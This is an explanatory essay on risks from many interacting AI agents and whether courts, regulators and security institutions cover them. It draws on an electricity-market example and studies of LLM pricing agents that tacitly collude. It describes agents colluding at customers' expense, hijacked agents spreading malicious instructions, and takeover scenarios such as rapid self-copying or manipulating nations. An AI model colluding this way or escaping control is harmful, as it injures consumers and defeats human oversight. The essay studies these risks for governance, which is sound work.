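# Risks from many people and many AI systems interacting, and whether existing governance covers them

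## What changes when many people use many AI systems

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a task over many steps with little human direction. Companies and individuals now use agents to write software, answer customers and make payments. Much AI safety research is about whether a single AI system does what the person or company using it wants. When many people and organisations use their own agents, the agents also affect one another, and their interactions can cause harm even if every agent does exactly what its owner asked. Courts, regulators and security services already handle many harms that several parties cause together, but researchers disagree about whether these institutions would prevent the worst harms that interacting agents could cause.

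In a hypothetical example, twenty companies in one region generate, store or resell electricity. Each has an AI agent that buys and sells power on the regional market day and night, and no company can inspect another's agent.

### Principals, agents and delegation

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) define an agent as a system that works in a loop. A large language model, which is software trained on huge quantities of text, plans a step. Surrounding software carries out the step with whatever tools the agent has, such as a web browser or a trading account, then returns the outcome to the model as new input, and the loop repeats. In one turn of the loop, an agent that trades electricity might read the weather forecast, offer ten megawatts for six o'clock, check whether anyone bought them, and revise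 its next offer. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is not an agent in this sense because it has no loop. Reid and colleagues use words such as "plan", "negotiate" and "collude" to describe what agents do and what follows from it, without implying human understanding or intent, which seems the right policy.

The principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for, which here is each electricity company. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) chose the term "delegation" for handing a task to an AI system. A company counts as one principal only if it is organised well enough to give its agent consistent instructions. If the trading desk and the maintenance department give the same agent conflicting instructions, they are two principals.

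Single-principal alignment, which some authors call "single/single alignment", is the degree to which one AI system does what its principal wants. An agent can fall short by misreading an instruction, for example, or by pursuing a goal its principal never set. The definition covers only the system and its principal, so an agent that did everything a burglar wanted would be fully aligned with the burglar.

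### One or many principals, one or many systems

Counting the principals and the AI systems gives four cases.

When a woman asks her AI assistant to book a dentist's appointment, one person is using one system. If the assistant books the wrong day, she notices and corrects the mistake.

One principal may use several AI systems. For example, a household might have one system to charge the car and another to run the heating. If both wait for the cheapest electricity, they may both switch on at two in the morning and blow the fuse. Neither system has malfunctioned, but the owner has authority over both and can change a setting. One principal can also have far more systems than this. *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (Davenport, 2026) reports that OpenAI set about 10,000 agents to work on one mathematical problem. Davenport doubts that people can keep track of more than about ten agents, so an owner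 may have full authority over thousands of agents but little idea of what they are doing.

When one AI system has several principals, their wishes can conflict. For example, four flatmates might share an AI-controlled thermostat, and one might want 17 degrees while another wants 22. However reliably the thermostat follows instructions, somebody has to decide whose wishes count.

Suppose hundreds of people each ask their own AI assistant to book a restaurant table for a Friday night. Each assistant holds tables at three restaurants to be sure of getting one, then cancels the other two at the last minute. Every restaurant looks full at six o'clock and has empty tables at eight. Each assistant made a sensible choice for its own principal, but nobody owns all the assistants, so nobody can change how they all book. This is a multi-principal, multi-agent setting, as is the case of the twenty electricity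 traders. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) makes the same distinction between a population of agents with one owner and agents with different owners that routinely deal with each other.

### How two faithful agents can leave both principals worse off

The prisoner's dilemma is a standard example of this problem in game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose two of the electricity companies, A and B, send power over the same transmission line. Each agent can reserve only the capacity it needs (restraint) or reserve extra to crowd out the other (defection). The table gives A's profit first, then B's.

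| | B's agent restrains | B's agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| A's agent restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A's agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B's agent shows restraint, A earns 3 from restraint and 5 from defection. If B's agent defects, A earns 0 from restraint and 1 from defection. Defection is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. Two agents that faithfully serve their principals therefore both defect, and each company earns 1 instead of the 3 it would have earned if both agents had shown restraint.

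Aligning each agent better with its own principal does not help, because neither agent made a mistake. An agent that held back would cost its principal money whatever the other agent did. The result depends on what the principals want. If each company valued the other's profit at more than two thirds of its own, restraint would be the better choice whatever the other agent did. (At exactly two thirds, restraint against a restrained partner is worth 3 plus two thirds of the partner's 3, which equals the 5 from defecting.) Competing companies seldom value each other's profit that highly.

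Communication alone helps less than one might hope. The agents can promise each other restraint, but if one keeps its promise, the other still gets 5 by breaking its own and 3 by keeping it. Communication works when the obstacle is uncertainty about what the other agent will do, not the temptation to defect. If the 5 were a 2, each agent would do best by restraining if it expected the other to restrain, and by defecting if it expected the other to defect. A believable promise of restraint from one agent would then give the other reason to restrain too.

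Repetition does more to encourage restraint. Suppose the agents meet on the line repeatedly, and each shows restraint until the other defects, then defects in every later round. A single defection gains 2 at once (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). Restraint therefore does at least as well as defection if the agents can expect at least one more round on average, which means at least an even chance, after each round, that another will follow. This result depends on three conditions. First, there must be no known last round, since both agents would defect in it, which would remove the reason for restraint in the round before, and so on back to the start. Second, each agent must be able to tell what the other did. Third, each must recognise the other when they next meet, which is far from certain with software. Reid and colleagues point out that agents' identities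 are transient and that threats such as dismissal do not deter them. With twenty companies, an agent that retaliates by crowding the line also hurts eighteen companies that did nothing wrong.

An enforceable contract works even if the companies meet only once. If both sign an agreement that penalizes a defector by more than 2, defection earns less than 3 against a restrained partner and less than 0 against a defector, so restraint is best whatever the other company does. The hard part is enforcement, because if only one breach in four is detected, the penalty has to exceed 8 to have the same average effect. Someone also needs the power to collect the penalty from either company. Reid and colleagues sort whole deployments of agents by how much of this common authority exists.

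The table shows outcomes only for A and B. Suppose "restraint" meant keeping prices high and "defection" meant undercutting the other seller. The numbers and the remedies could be the same, but the remedies would now produce a cartel at the expense of every household in the region. This is collusion, which is cooperation among agents that benefits them or their principals and harms others, with or without an explicit agreement. Whether it is good to make agents better at cooperating therefore depends on how their cooperation affects everyone else.

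*When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) argues that a group of aligned agents may not be aligned as a collective. In its parable, a hundred fishing boats hear a warning that there are whales ahead. Ninety turn back, and only the ten that go on come home with a catch, so fewer captains will turn back next time. The paper adds that some agents will always be badly aligned or deliberately unaligned. It borrows Thomas Hobbes's idea that people without a common power over them live in constant strife, and describes agents as operating in waters with no harbourmaster, fines or reputations.

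The first conclusion is sound, as the table proves for two agents. The description of the conditions in which agents operate is more doubtful. An agent may have no reputation, but the company behind it has one, along with a licence, a bank account and an address where a court can contact it. The main dispute is over how much these existing ties already do the job of an overseeing authority.

### How far agents have spread by late 2026

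Use of AI agents is growing fastest in big companies. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40 percent of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion reported scaling AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 percent. The 1,719 respondents, from 97 countries, were describing their own employers, and Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, warns against reading the survey as a count of firms or as proof that any company uses AI throughout its business.

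Reid and colleagues talked to insurers, online marketplaces, financial firms and start-ups, and found that in mid-2026 few organisations deliberately connected agents to each other. Most used agents internally, where staff or automatic tests could check the output, or gave them narrow jobs with customers, such as processing documents. Often only one agent was active at a time. Some unplanned interactions did occur. Employees' agents encountered each other in shared documents and calendars, and consumers' personal agents began to use services that companies had built for people.

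That picture comes from a small set of conversations at one point in time, and businesses are building the connections quickly. In June, Mastercard launched a service for payments between agents (PYMNTS, *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other*, 2026). By October, Meta, Shopify, Stripe, Walmart and others were developing an open standard for how personal agents deal with businesses (PYMNTS, *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses*, 2026). In November, rival AI companies were reportedly working on common protocols so that their agents could communicate (PYMNTS, *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation*, 2026). One principal's agent reaches another's through shared networks, protocols and payment systems like these.

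*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest expert assessment of the dangers, written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. It describes agents as riskier than systems that only produce text for people to review, because people have fewer chances to step in before an agent's mistake does damage. Interaction adds further risks, since one agent can take another's error as fact and pass it on. Agents can also miscoordinate, come into conflict or collude, and those that share an underlying model can all fail in the same way at once. In one of the documented failures the report lists, agents mismanaged a shared resource because each one's incentives conflicted with the welfare of the group, as in the transmission line example.

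They also state that evidence of such failures in deployed systems is limited, which should lower confidence in precise forecasts. The limited evidence is a weaker reason for reassurance, because they published in February 2026, before the payment service and standards just described, when few organisations had connected their agents.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Most failures of AI systems so far have been ordinary in scale. Bengio and colleagues list medical misdiagnoses, errors in legal briefs and financial losses. Here, "catastrophe" means harm on the scale of mass death, lasting collapse of essential systems, or permanent loss of human control over society.

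Suppose the twenty trading agents react to each other's offers in a way that sends prices soaring, bankrupts three companies and blacks out a city for a night. This would be a serious accident, and people might die, but engineers would restore the power, courts would sort out who owed what, and the regulator would rewrite the rules before the next winter. It would become a catastrophe if the failure spread to neighbouring grids and damaged equipment that takes months to replace, so that water, hospitals and food supplies failed across whole countries. A serious accident differs from a catastrophe in its scale and in whether recovery is possible, though reasonable people would classify some borderline cases differently.

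Loss of control might happen without a sudden disaster. Bengio and colleagues define it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. Experts disagree widely about how likely it is. Some consider it implausible, and others think it could end in human extinction.

This distinction matters for judging institutions because much of the law works after the event, by compensating victims and encouraging others to be careful. That can work very well for blackouts that last a night. It may not work for a catastrophe, which could leave no one to compensate and no opportunity to apply what was learned.

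### The layers of existing governance

Existing governance means the laws, regulators, standards, company rules and security institutions in force in December 2026, leaving proposals aside. It has three layers.

General and sector law includes contract law, liability for damage, competition law, and the rules for particular industries such as finance and energy. Most of it predates AI agents, but it still applies to a company that trades through software. How its general principles apply to agents' conduct is less settled, and Reid and colleagues leave that question to legal scholars and regulators.

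AI-specific rules include laws written for AI, technical standards, and AI developers' safety policies. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated such policies in 2025. They also write that most risk management is voluntary, though a few jurisdictions are starting to make some practices legal requirements.

Security institutions include the police, the armed forces, and the agencies that defend computer networks and essential services. Some have begun to address AI agents directly. In 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate, a national cyber security and intelligence agency, published guidance with its Five Eyes partners on adopting AI agents carefully.

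All three layers affect the electricity traders. An energy regulator sets the terms on which the companies trade, AI rules fall mainly on the developers whose models the companies use, and the cyber defence agency becomes involved if somebody hijacks an agent to attack the grid.

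## Mapping the system and choosing a framework

To find out whether these layers cover the twenty electricity traders, a regulator would first need a description of the traders and everything that connects them. Several groups of researchers have proposed ways to describe such systems and sort what can go wrong in them, and the regulator would reach different conclusions about the same market depending on whose categories they used.

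### Drawing the map

A map of a multi-agent system consists of the principals, their agents, the links between agents, and the shared infrastructure that carries those links. Reid and colleagues count any channel through which one agent affects another as a link, including messages and files that one agent writes and another reads. Shared infrastructure means the networks, protocols, registries, marketplaces and payment systems that agents use to affect one another.

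Suppose that fifteen of the twenty electricity companies run their trading agents on the same large language model, and the other five each use a different one. Every agent reads the market price and makes offers that help set it, so each agent affects all the others. This makes 190 linked pairs (20 × 19 ÷ 2), which a first sketch of the market might leave out because the agents never send each other messages. In 105 of those pairs (15 × 14 ÷ 2), both agents run on the same model.

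The shared model belongs on the map because it could make fifteen agents err in the same way at the same moment, even though it is not a link and nothing passes through it from one agent to another. This shared reliance is called a model monoculture. It is a deliberate choice when a single company uses the same model everywhere, but it usually happens by accident across companies, and Reid and colleagues point out that no company can see it unless the shared rules require disclosure. Whoever draws the map therefore has to ask all twenty which model they use.

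The map also needs a boundary. It could include the weather service that sells forecasts to the traders, for example, or the agents that some households may soon use to shop around for cheaper electricity. A sensible rule is to include anything that could change the behavior of several agents at once, which brings in the weather service. Even a careful map goes out of date, because an agent can start helper agents or open a new channel while it works. Reid and colleagues count every running copy as a separate agent, even if the copies are identical.

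### Which rules bind every pair of agents

After mapping the system, an analyst can identify which rules bind both agents in each pair. Reid and colleagues define three governance tiers by the least common governance that binds any two interacting agents.

Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent. It can set each agent's permissions, read all the logs and switch everything off. The Australian telecoms company Telstra, for example, has tried out agents that detect a network outage and move important services to working equipment.

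Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents in a shared environment and accept common rules, but each controls only its own agents. The participants may write the rules themselves or accept those of a mediator, such as the owner of a marketplace. Their interests may align or conflict. Reid and colleagues compare this tier to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because an international framework covers both.

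In open environments, agents interact with unknown parties on public infrastructure, and no single authority covers them all. It is safest to assume that any unknown party may be hostile. Some order can still develop if enough participants voluntarily adopt the same standards, an arrangement Reid and colleagues call polycentric governance.

The electricity market belongs in the federated tier because its twenty companies compete under rules set by the market operator, which matches offers to buy and sell. Reid and colleagues put existing automated bidding in the same tier, including Tesla's Autobidder, which trades for a large battery at Hornsdale in South Australia.

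A single new agent can change the answer. Suppose a household's agent starts haggling over tariffs with one of the retailers' agents. The market's rules do not bind the household, so this pair belongs in the open tier, although nothing has changed among the original twenty. Reid and colleagues warn that a company can miss this if it built a service for human customers and a customer sends an agent instead. An agent can also leave the governed environment if a stranger persuades it to continue a conversation on a channel its company does not control.

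Checking pair by pair can miss that nobody has authority over the whole group. Suppose there were no market operator and the twenty companies had signed 190 separate contracts, one for each pair. Rules would bind every pair, but nobody would have the power to suspend trading for all twenty at once.

### From a risk factor to a harm

Reid and colleagues also describe how failures happen. A risk factor is a condition that makes failure more likely, though a company can have one for years without harm. A failure mode is a particular way the system goes wrong when one or more risk factors take effect, and the consequence is the harm that follows.

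Suppose one winter afternoon the shared model wrongly predicts that electricity will sell for far more at eight o'clock than at six. All fifteen agents that use the model hold back power to sell later. At six the region runs short, the price rises sharply, and the operator has to cut off several districts. The risk factor is the monoculture, the failure is that fifteen separate decisions coincide and destabilise the market, and the consequence is the blackout.

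Safeguards can act at different points on this chain. Prevention, such as a limit on how many traders may use one model, acts before a failure. Recovery, such as an automatic pause in trading, limits the damage once a failure has begun. Both depend on foundations such as reliable records of which agent did what, and on tests that show whether the safeguards work. The chain also branches, since one risk factor can contribute to several failures and one failure can have several causes. Even if the fifteen companies switched to fifteen different models, a bad forecast from the weather service could mislead all twenty agents.

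The failure modes fall into four groups. Agents can miscoordinate, or spread errors or malicious instructions to one another, even inside one organisation. When organisations share an environment, competing interests can also cause strategic failures, and the combined effect of many agents can damage the environment itself, as in the six o'clock shortage.

Reid and colleagues identify four governance practices that multi-agent systems strain. Attribution means tracing an outcome to the agents and principals that caused it. Authorisation means ensuring each agent acts with a mandate from its principal. Oversight means keeping agents' activity visible to people who can understand it and step in. Evaluation means checking that a system is fit for its purpose, before launch and for as long as it runs.

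All four get harder from one tier to the next. A company that owns every agent can trace a bad trade through its own records. After the six o'clock shortage, the evidence would be in twenty companies' logs, which might not fit together. In an open environment, some agents might have no verifiable identity.

To illustrate authorisation, Reid and colleagues imagine a company that gives its purchasing agent a $20,000 spending limit, then cuts it to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Within one organisation, a manager could reverse the decision, but here another company is relying on the deal, and the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

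Oversight is harder because each of the fifteen electricity companies sees only its own agent's reasoning, and nobody at any of them knows that the other fourteen agents are about to do the same thing. Evaluation is harder too, since a company can test its agent only against imitations of its rivals' agents unless the market's rules provide for joint tests.

The tiers are the clearest available guide to who could act on a problem, but they leave out some important cases. Reid and colleagues cover only agents built on large language models, and they do not examine failures in which a human principal breaks the agreed rules, such as a company ordering its agent to rig prices. The tiers also do not measure severity, since a muddled hotel booking and a regional blackout could both happen under federated governance.

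### What the agents are trying to achieve

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from the agents' goals and distinguishes three failure modes. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different but partly overlapping goals miss an outcome that would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as in a market.

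This definition of "conflict" covers much more than fighting. The two companies that each earned 1 on the transmission line, when both could have earned 3, were in conflict by this definition, although neither threatened the other.

Hammond and colleagues demonstrated miscoordination with two copies of GPT-3.5, an older language model, in simulated traffic. They trained one copy on American driving conventions, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian conventions, under which they pull over to the left. The models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 without this training. Each copy had learned a good rule, but the two rules were incompatible. The result shows that training each agent well can make them coordinate worse, though forty simulations with an old model are poor evidence of how often this would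 happen on real roads.

Miscoordination should become less common as AI systems get better at communicating. Hammond and colleagues are less hopeful about conflict and collusion. In both, the agents' goals work against the outcome people want, so more capable agents may make both problems worse.

Seven risk factors can contribute to these failures, largely regardless of the agents' goals. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

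| Risk factor | What it involves | Example in the electricity market |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others do not | One company knows that its largest plant will close tomorrow for repairs |
| Network effects | Small changes to agents or their connections greatly change how the group behaves | An update to the shared model changes fifteen agents overnight |
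| Selection pressures | Training or competition rewards undesirable behaviour | Companies keep whichever agent earns most, even if it does so by hoarding line capacity |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents adapt to each other in feedback loops | Each agent raises its offer because the others just did |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make or believe promises that would benefit both | Two agents would gain by sharing a line, but neither trusts the other to do so |
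| Emergent agency | A group has goals or abilities that no member has | Together the agents can create a shortage that none could cause alone |
| Multi-agent security | Interaction creates new openings for attackers | A criminal hijacks one agent and uses it to mislead the rest |

Hammond and colleagues do not claim that this list is complete or that its entries never overlap. It is mainly useful for suggesting things to check. It is less useful for judging institutions, because its perspective is mainly technical, and for judging catastrophes, because its examples are deliberately modest in scale. It also leaves out risks that would arise in much the same way with a single AI system, including ordinary misalignment.

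### Who built the system and what they intended

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts society-wide harms from AI by who was responsible, which is what courts and regulators generally want to know. It uses a tree of five yes-or-no questions, and the first "no" determines the type of harm.

1. Is a unified group, such as a company or an army, primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the harm is a diffusion of responsibility.
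2. Did the creators expect a major effect on society? If not, the harm is bigger than expected, as when a research prototype leaks out of a laboratory.
3. Did they expect a substantial risk to society? If not, it is worse than expected, as when a popular product turns out to create problems for people who do not use it.
4. Did they intend harm? If not, it is wilful indifference, as when a company tolerates pollution for the sake of profit.
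5. Were they acting for a state? If not, it is criminal weaponisation, and if so, it is state weaponisation.

Every possible harm fits into a category because each question has only two answers. Critch and Russell took this method from fault tree analysis, which engineers use to make sure they have considered every way a machine can fail. They concede that completeness alone is of little use. Sorting disasters by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover every case, but it wouldn't help anyone understand them. They chose to classify harms by accountability because doing so could help people find new risks and identify policies that might help.

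Of the six types of risk, diffusion of responsibility matters most for interacting agents. Critch and Russell's example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and erased more than $1 trillion from the US stock market within minutes. People later reversed the damage. The other five types all require a creator with expectations and intentions, so this one also covers harms that nobody in particular created.

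*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which covers ways AI might kill everyone, notes that TASRA has no variable for whether people helped cause a catastrophe, or how many did. This is a fair point, though TASRA's first question does separate a unified group from a scattered one. Two careless companies and two million careless users would both count as diffusion of responsibility, but a court could deal with the two companies far more easily.

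### Whether people could still stop it

For the very worst outcomes, Critch and Krueger introduced "prepotence" in ARCHES. An AI system is prepotent if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and no group of people could stop or reverse the change, even if they all agreed that they should.

A system could become prepotent without being more intelligent than people in every way. Critch and Krueger name three abilities that might be enough: doing better science and engineering than all the top human experts together, copying itself too fast for anyone to respond, or manipulating whole nations into giving up their resources. They compare rapid self-copying to a virus, which can kill an animal without being more intelligent than the animal. They also define an "AI system" as any collection of automated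 decision-makers, whether or not they cooperate, so a population of agents could be prepotent even if none of its members was.

Critch and Krueger call the prepotent system misaligned if humanity could not survive the change. They list five ways in which someone might deploy such a system. One is uncoordinated development, where no single team is responsible for the system. For example, one group's AI might acquire a crucial missing ability from an algorithm that another group has published. In the other four, a single team builds the system and either fails to recognise that it is prepotent, fails to recognise that it is misaligned, loses control over whether to deploy it, or deploys it knowingly.

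Four social conditions make these mistakes more likely: unsafe races to develop AI, the economic displacement of humans, human enfeeblement (people losing abilities because they depend on machines), and a breakdown in honest discussion of the risks.

ARCHES also names the four combinations of one or many people with one or many AI systems, putting the number of people first: single/single, single/multi, multi/single and multi/multi delegation. In each case, people need to understand what the AI will do, to give it instructions, and to regain control if those fail. Critch and Krueger expect single/single cases to turn into multi/multi ones. Once one person can delegate to a powerful system, others will want a share in controlling it, and its makers or their rivals will have reasons to copy it.

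Critch and Krueger set out two views on whether society would cope with multi/multi delegation. Optimists can point to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which countries signed 14 years after scientists discovered the problem. Pessimists can point to the flash crash, or to the First World War, when military tactics lagged far behind the new weapons. Critch and Krueger do not predict which view will prove right, but recommend preparing for it before the world urgently needs solutions. The ozone example offers limited reassurance, because agents that trade around the clock could do a great deal in 14 years.

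The definition of prepotence leaves out dangerous systems that people could stop if they all agreed to, but might never agree to stop. Critch and Krueger acknowledge that humanity could die out this way despite having the means to survive at every step, but they set the possibility aside. This is a serious omission for anyone judging governance, because getting people to act together in time is a large part of what institutions are for.

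### One bad evening under four frameworks

The six o'clock shortage looks different under each framework.

| Framework | Classification | Who or what to examine first |
|---|---|---|
| Reid and colleagues | Federated governance; damage to the shared environment | The market operator, which could pause trading |
| Hammond and colleagues | Network effects; no clear failure mode | The similarity of the fifteen agents |
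| Critch and Russell (TASRA) | Diffusion of responsibility, or worse than expected | The developer of the shared model |
| Critch and Krueger (ARCHES) | Multi/multi delegation; not prepotent | Whether people could still stop the harm |

None of Hammond and colleagues' three failure modes fits the evening well. It was not miscoordination, because the agents did not share a goal, or collusion, because they were not cooperating. It would strictly count as conflict if another outcome had been better for some of the companies and worse for none, but the cause was a shared mistake rather than a clash of interests. Hammond and colleagues allow for such cases by treating incompetence and vulnerability under the risk factors. Their chart of case studies links the 2010 flash crash to two risk factors, network effects and destabilising dynamics, and to none of the failure modes.

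Under TASRA, the type of harm depends on whether "the technology" means the population of twenty traders or the model that made the mistake. Nobody created the population, which points to diffusion of responsibility. The model, however, was created by one developer. If the developer expected it to have a major effect on society and foresaw no serious risk, the harm counts as worse than expected. If the developer knew about the fault and kept selling the model, the harm counts as wilful indifference. Diffusion of responsibility suggests new rules for the whole market, while the other two types suggest action against the developer.

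Under ARCHES, the evening's events are not an existential risk, because the operator could suspend the market and engineers could direct the power stations by hand. This verdict seems right for one evening in one region, but it might change if the same model came to run power, water and transport in many countries, and people there had forgotten how to manage without it.

The four frameworks are best used together. Hammond and colleagues' lists help an analyst think of possible failures, and the TASRA questions help establish who should be held responsible for them. Prepotence is the most severe case, and the tiers show who can intervene.

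### When nobody knows who the principals are

All four frameworks work much better if somebody can list the principals. This was impossible on Moltbook, a website that opened on 27 January 2026 for AI agents to post, comment and vote, as people do on Reddit. The site soon reported more than 1.5 million registered agents. Within days, the cloud security firm Wiz found that anyone online could read the site's database. *Hacking Moltbook*, Wiz's account of the discovery, reports only about 17,000 human owners behind those agents, an average of 88 each. One person could register millions of agents, and people could post while posing as agents.

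Later research made the number of agents look even less certain. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), which followed the site until 6 October, found that about 185,000 agents, around 12 percent of those registered, had ever posted or commented. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), a study of the first two months, reports that researchers cannot tell whether a given account is an autonomous agent, an agent directed by a person, or a person. The 17,000 figure is also uncertain because it is a count of owner accounts, and one person may have opened several.

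Suppose two Moltbook accounts recommend the same investment. If one person runs both, this is single/multi delegation under singular governance, and the apparent agreement is worthless as evidence. Reid and colleagues call it a Sybil attack when one party poses as many. If two strangers own the accounts, the agents are in the open tier, and they may be colluding or may have reached the same view independently. An outsider cannot tell which of these is true, and cannot answer even the first TASRA question.

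Knowing who owned an agent would not always show who was controlling it. The database also exposed the digital keys that agents used to prove their identity. *Lessons from Moltbook*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, explains that anyone with such a key could have acted as someone else's agent. Moltbook secured the database within hours of hearing from Wiz.

Moltbook was a hastily built experiment with little at stake, so it is a poor guide to an electricity market that registers companies before they can trade. It is more useful as a warning about open environments, which may soon be much larger. Meta agreed to buy Moltbook in March, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). In October, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he wanted to connect billions of Meta's Muse agents in one network (Yildirim, *Zuckerberg Wants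 To Build A Giant Online Network Of AI Agents*, 2026).

According to eWeek's *Meta Just Purchased Moltbook, a Social Network Run by Bots*, Meta internally described Moltbook as a way for agents to verify their identities and stay tied to human owners. This favourable description is hard to reconcile with what Wiz found, though Meta has the resources to build better checks. If it built them, Meta would have a good map of its own network, and regulators would probably depend on Meta to see it.

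### Five questions about coverage

A good map and a suitable framework don't establish whether existing institutions would deal with a given failure. Five questions help break that problem down. They don't come from a published framework and are used here only to organize the comparison between institutions.

1. Does some institution have authority over all the parties?
2. Would it see the failure?
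3. Could it identify who is responsible?
4. Could it act in time?
5. Does it have a remedy that works?

In the six o'clock shortage, the market operator has authority over the twenty companies, but not over the developer of the model that misled fifteen of them. Because it sees every offer, the operator would notice that power was missing, but it might not know why. It could trace each offer to a registered company, but dividing responsibility between the fifteen companies and the developer would be harder and might take a court years.

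Timing could be the weakest point. If the market runs a new round of trading every five minutes and the operator's staff need half an hour to understand what is happening, six rounds will pass before they act. An automatic pause would be quicker if someone had set it up to recognise this kind of trouble. Fines and compensation might be adequate remedies for a blackout of a few hours, but not for a catastrophe.

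The five questions overlap with the four practices, since attribution helps identify who is responsible and oversight helps people see a failure and respond. But the practices are mainly tasks for those who run agents or the environments agents share, while the questions also apply to courts, regulators and security services that run no agents.

Coverage can fail at any of the five points. If the answer to each question were independently "yes" nine times in ten, all five would be "yes" only about 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). Different institutions can supply different answers, as when a regulator spots a problem and the police find the culprit, but they have to share what they know quickly enough. The answers also depend on the type of failure. For example, an operator might easily catch one company hoarding transmission capacity but miss fifteen agents making the same honest mistake.

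## Checking for conflict, collusion and overuse of shared resources

The fifteen agents behind the six o'clock shortage all made the same mistake, but agents can also do harm when none of them is mistaken, because their principals want different things. Sellers' agents may keep prices high at customers' expense. Agents in a dispute may fail to reach a bargain that both sides would prefer, and agents that share a resource may use it up.

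### How sellers can keep prices high without an agreement

Suppose two electricity companies each earn a profit of 2 per round of trading while both keep their prices high. If one undercuts the other, it takes some of its rival's customers and earns 3. The rival then retaliates, as in the transmission line example, by cutting its own price and keeping it low, and both earn 1 in every later round.

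Whether undercutting is worthwhile depends on the seller's patience, written δ, which is the value it places today on one unit of profit in the next round. A seller with a δ of 0.9 would as soon have 9 now as 10 next round. Write C for the profit from colluding, D for the profit from deviating and N for the profit from normal competition. Colluding for ever is worth C + δC + δ²C and so on, which adds up to C ÷ (1 − δ). Deviating is worth D once and N in every later round, or D + δN ÷ (1 − δ). Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that colluding is at least as good when C ≥ (1 − δ)D + δN, which rearranges to:

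δ ≥ (D − C) ÷ (D − N)

With profits of 3, 2 and 1, the threshold is (3 − 2) ÷ (3 − 1) = 0.5. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this condition for two sellers, both of whom must meet it. It also shows that the threshold rises with the price the sellers try to hold, because a higher price makes undercutting more tempting.

Collusion is harder to sustain when price cuts are secret. If a rival notices undercutting with probability ρ, the threshold becomes (D − C) ÷ (D − C + ρ(C − N)). With the same profits, the threshold is 0.5 when rivals notice every price cut and 0.8 when they notice one in four. A public price feed therefore makes collusion easier by helping sellers notice undercutting, even though it also helps customers compare prices.

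Collusion is also harder with more sellers. If n sellers share the business equally, one undercutter could take all of it, and competition would leave no profit for anyone, the threshold for δ is 1 − 1/n. That is 0.5 for two sellers and 0.95 for twenty. Sellers that trade every five minutes would easily exceed both thresholds, because a dollar in the next round is worth practically the same as a dollar now. Even at an interest rate of 5 percent a year, δ exceeds 0.999999. Impatience is therefore unlikely to prevent collusion between software agents that trade this fast. They would still have to settle on a price without discussing it, and to tell a rival's price cut from ordinary noise. Experiments are needed to find out whether real agents would reach the kind of collusion that this condition allows.

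### What the pricing experiments found

The best-known early experiment, by Calvano and colleagues in 2020, used Q-learning, a method in which a program tries out prices and keeps a running score of how profitable each one was. The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to respond to a price cut by lowering their own prices, then gradually raising them again over several rounds. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer explain in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) that such programs need long and costly training and are easy for competitors to exploit, so it was unclear whether companies would ever use them. Some economists think the high prices arose because the programs stopped experimenting too early.

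Language models are already trained, which removes the first of these obstacles. Fish and her co-authors had two agents running on GPT-4 set prices against each other for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profit. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not suggest colluding, and the agents could not send each other messages. The researchers ran each of two versions of the instructions 21 times, and both led to prices above the competitive level. The version that repeated the importance of profit, instead of mentioning that a lower price usually sells more, led to higher prices and to total profits close to a monopolist's.

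They then tested whether the concern about price wars in the agents' notes affected their pricing. They reset the simulation to an earlier round and replaced an agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent set substantially higher prices than it had without the change, so the concern was at least partly driving the agents' pricing. In February 2026 they repeated the pricing experiment with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, compared with 1.47 expected under competition and 1.92 under a monopoly.

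These markets had two sellers running the same model. Keppo and colleagues varied the sellers, using a smaller open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. They ran each arrangement ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds per run.

| Sellers | Average price | Rise above 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one concerned only with today's profit | 1.62 | 10% |
| One that sees its rival's past prices, one that does not | 1.58 | 7% |
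| Three patient | 2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient | 1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient | 1.51 | 3% |

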